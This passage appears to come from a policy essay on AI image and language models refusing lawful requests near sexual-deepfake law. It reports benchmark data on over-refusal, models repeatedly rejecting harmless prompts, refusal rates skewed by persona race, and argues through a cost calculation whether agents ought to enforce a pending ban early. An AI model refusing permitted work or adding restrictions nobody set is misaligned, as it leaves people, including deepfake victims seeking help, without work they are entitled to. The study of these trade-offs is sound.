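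Medical and artistic nudity is often lawful, but it is easy to misread. A surgeon might use a patient's photograph, with her consent, to show the likely result of a breast reconstruction. A filter could block this as a request to add bare breasts to a picture of a real woman. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, but this helps only if the system recognises the reason.

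People trying to reduce the harm from deepfakes run into the same filters as people making them. A victim who describes a fake of herself so that an agent can draft a removal request uses much of the same vocabulary as someone ordering a fake. A moderator who asks a model whether a picture breaks a platform's rules has to show it the picture. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a method for removing concepts such as nudity from image models. The team considered using a commercial image service to prepare their data, but in September 2026 the service rejected their first request when it checked the output. They did not upload their explicit material or try to get round the safeguards, and instead built the data with models on their own machines.

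Developers' rules also limit legal help. Anthropic lets Claude explain in general what a law says, but a company that uses Claude to advise victims on their own cases must have a qualified person review the advice before they rely on it. Anthropic also forbids using its products to suggest whether to charge somebody, and OpenAI requires approval for law enforcement uses. The police officer who wanted help with charges over the model found in the flat might get none from either company, even for the plainly illegal images.

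### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing lawful, harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones. The most relevant measurements come from *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of image generators. A language model wrote its 4,600 prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, in nine categories including sexual content, privacy and illegal activities. A model then screened the prompts for safety, and people checked a sample of 100 from each category. In every category, the checkers agreed with the model on at least 92 per cent of the prompts it had passed as harmless.

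The main comparison used 1,800 of these prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. The researchers tested DALL-E 3 through its programming interface (API) and on the web, where they used only 100 prompts per category. The table gives the percentage of prompts each system refused.

| System | Harmless, all categories | Harmless, sexual category | Harmful, sexual category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
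| DALL-E 3 (API) | 18.5 | 34.0 | 98.5 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 62.0 | 99.5 |
| DALL-E 3 (web) | 51.7 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898, where 1 would mean an identical ordering). But the trade-off is not fixed, since in the sexual category DALL-E 3's API refused nearly as many harmful prompts as Imagen 3 and half as many harmless ones.

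In the category of illegal activities, which is directly relevant to law-following, FLUX1.1 Pro and the web version of DALL-E 3 refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. For example, a system refused a video-game scene about smuggling heroin but accepted a realistic scene of smugglers planning their routes. The refusal seems to have depended on the topic rather than on whether the picture would do harm.

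These rates overstate how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse. The 2025 rates may also be too high or too low for current products, because the systems are old. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for example, describes added safeguards for new risks.

Developers know that their systems can refuse legitimate requests. When OpenAI (2025) tested the image generator in GPT-4o, it measured both whether the system produced forbidden output and whether it refused requests it should have accepted. Anthropic warns in its usage policy that a blocked request does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

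Newer models still refuse some harmless requests by mistake. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that GPT Image 2 would not draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless story prompts as "violative cyber content" and kept rejecting them when the researchers tried again. These are isolated examples from a small set of tasks, so they do not show how often such refusals happen in general.

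Language models' refusal rates vary widely from one subject to another. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biology research prompts. In the standard version of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of the benign trials (twelve prompts asked five times each). Across all prompts, including borderline ones, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent. Refusal rates also depended on how the request was framed. Amazon Nova Pro's rate was 0.6 per cent in the standard version and 86.7 per cent in one of the four others.

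By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military rules, such as when soldiers may open fire, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions. This suggests that models can discuss what a law permits without refusing, even on a violent subject. But the few refusals tended to come in the most serious situations, such as the handling of detainees, where not answering could do the most damage.

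An average refusal rate can also hide which groups are refused most. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked language models to answer an abortion survey as 627 different women. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused, for 8 to 10 per cent of the personas. It refused for 8.1 per cent of white personas but 75 per cent of those whose race was listed as "Other". O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar worry, that law-following agents might learn to refuse men more often than women because men commit more violent crime. An agent guarding against deepfakes could likewise learn to distrust harmless requests that come from men or involve pictures of women.

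Caution about children can also lead models to refuse requests they should answer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared models on scenarios chosen because the models' answers differed widely, and found that some mistakenly refused requests because of the risk of child grooming. A teacher or parent asking how to recognise grooming may need an answer quickly.

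None of these studies tests requests that are lawful today but will become illegal on a known date, so there is no published rate of the extra mistakes early compliance would cause. Cheng and colleagues' method could be used to measure one, since they show that it adapts to a developer's own policy, such as a copyright rule that allows only works by dead authors. A researcher could write harmless and forbidden prompts based on section 66E and run them with the date set before and after 6 February 2026. Doing this once under the in-force rule and once under early compliance would show how many lawful requests the model refuses under each policy.

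### Enforcing a rule before it starts

Even an agent that read every request correctly could apply the law too strictly. Participants at the Cambridge workshop compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, in which authorities act on every breach. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, people often resent such enforcement even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. The proceedings give the example of European data protection law, where rules that regulators rarely apply could have effects legislators never intended if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement across the internet. The proceedings conclude that agents should probably not obey the law perfectly, at least for many laws.

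Legislators often write a broad rule because they expect people to apply it with judgement. The creation offence relies on prosecutors to decide whether a charge would be in the public interest, and on courts to decide whether someone, such as a satirist, had a reasonable excuse. An agent that refuses everything within the literal wording prevents them from exercising that judgement.

Early enforcement makes this problem worse in one respect. When an overzealous agent goes too far in enforcing an offence already in force, legislators did intend at least some enforcement. They intend none before the start date, so any earlier refusal that treats the offence as binding goes further than they meant. Courts also can't yet correct an agent's broad reading of the offence.

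In another respect, the objection is weaker for sexual deepfakes than for traffic law. Perfect enforcement of a speed limit is unpopular partly because drivers break it harmlessly every day, and the people who set the limit know this. Parliament is very unlikely to have wanted any non-consensual fake nudes to go unpunished. The objection applies mainly to borderline cases, such as satire or a disputed agreement between performers.

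Supporters of early refusal can also reply that mistakenly refusing a request is easier to put right than mistakenly helping to make a deepfake. A user whose harmless request the agent refuses can usually explain the request, complain or find another tool, but the person in a deepfake cannot undo the humiliation and may never get every copy removed. Lawfare describes women on X receiving a notification for each new image of themselves, each a new instance of harassment.

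This is a strong reply, but some wrongful refusals do lasting damage too. If an agent refuses to help a victim draft a removal request, more people may see the picture while she looks for help elsewhere. Irreversible harm is also a reason to refuse no matter what stage a ban has reached.

### A calculation with assumed figures

No developer has published the data needed to estimate how many harmless requests an agent would have to refuse for each harmful image it stopped, so every figure in this example is an assumption.

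Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests that neither existing law nor its developer's rules lead it to refuse, and 2 per cent of them, or 200, fall under a pending ban. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those 200 and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the other 9,800 would make 180 correct refusals and 490 wrong ones.

There are 490 wrongful refusals and 180 correct ones, or about 2.7 to 1. If each correct refusal prevents an image, refusing early does more good than harm only if preventing one image outweighs about 2.7 wrongful refusals. An error rate of 1 per cent would reduce the wrongful refusals to 98 and the threshold to about 0.5.

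Let p be the share of requests that the ban covers, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of other requests that it wrongly refuses. The threshold is f(1 − p) / (cp). The table gives the threshold under different assumptions to show which matter most.

| Assumptions | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban covers 2%, filter catches 90%, error rate 5% | 180 | 490 | 2.7 |
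| Error rate 1% | 180 | 98 | 0.5 |
| Ban covers 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 27.7 |
| Ban covers 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 0.2 |
| Error rate 34% | 180 | 3,332 | 18.5 |
| Filter catches 70%, error rate 8% | 140 | 784 | 5.6 |

The case for refusing early depends heavily on the share of requests that the ban covers. On Grok's public account in early January, that share may have been far above 2 per cent, given that AI Forensics found minimal attire in about half the images. Minimal attire is not the legal test, but even a share of 20 per cent would have made refusal an easy choice. The choice is harder for a general image editor with strong rules, because its filters have already removed most of the forbidden requests and those that remain are rare and hard to recognise.

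The row with a 34 per cent error rate uses the rate at which DALL-E 3's API refused harmless prompts in OVERT's sexual category. This is a pessimistic case because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts likely to cause mistakes, and most real requests are easier.

Refusing a request also does not always prevent the image. If half the users whom the agent rightly refused made the image with another tool, the 180 right refusals would prevent only 90 images, and the first threshold would double to about 5.4.

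If a developer builds the filter before the law's wording is settled, the text may still change. The British ban on nudification tools, for example, changed its treatment of consent between its announcement and the final Act, and for a time the bill also covered possession. A filter built for the wrong version can miss conduct that the final law forbids and refuse conduct that it allows, as in the table's last row. Even after the text is final, courts still have to interpret phrases such as "reasonable excuse".

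The harm of a sexual deepfake may still exceed these thresholds. Most wrongful refusals irritate users and waste some of their time, while a realistic fake nude can do lasting harm to the person it depicts. Few people would accept one such picture so that three strangers could edit their holiday photographs, and many would not accept it for thirty. The comparison is closer when the people wrongly refused are victims seeking help.

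But developers' own rules already forbid the worst sexual deepfakes, so many of the 200 breaches that early compliance would prevent in the example would be milder ones, such as the satirical picture of the prime minister or a nude scene whose actor agreed by text message. Preventing one of these may not be worth 2.7 wrongful refusals. The rest would be serious cases that existing filters had missed, and the developer can look for those without waiting for a bill or copying its wording. A filter aimed only at realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented would also be more clearly defined than a draft statute, and should make fewer mistakes.
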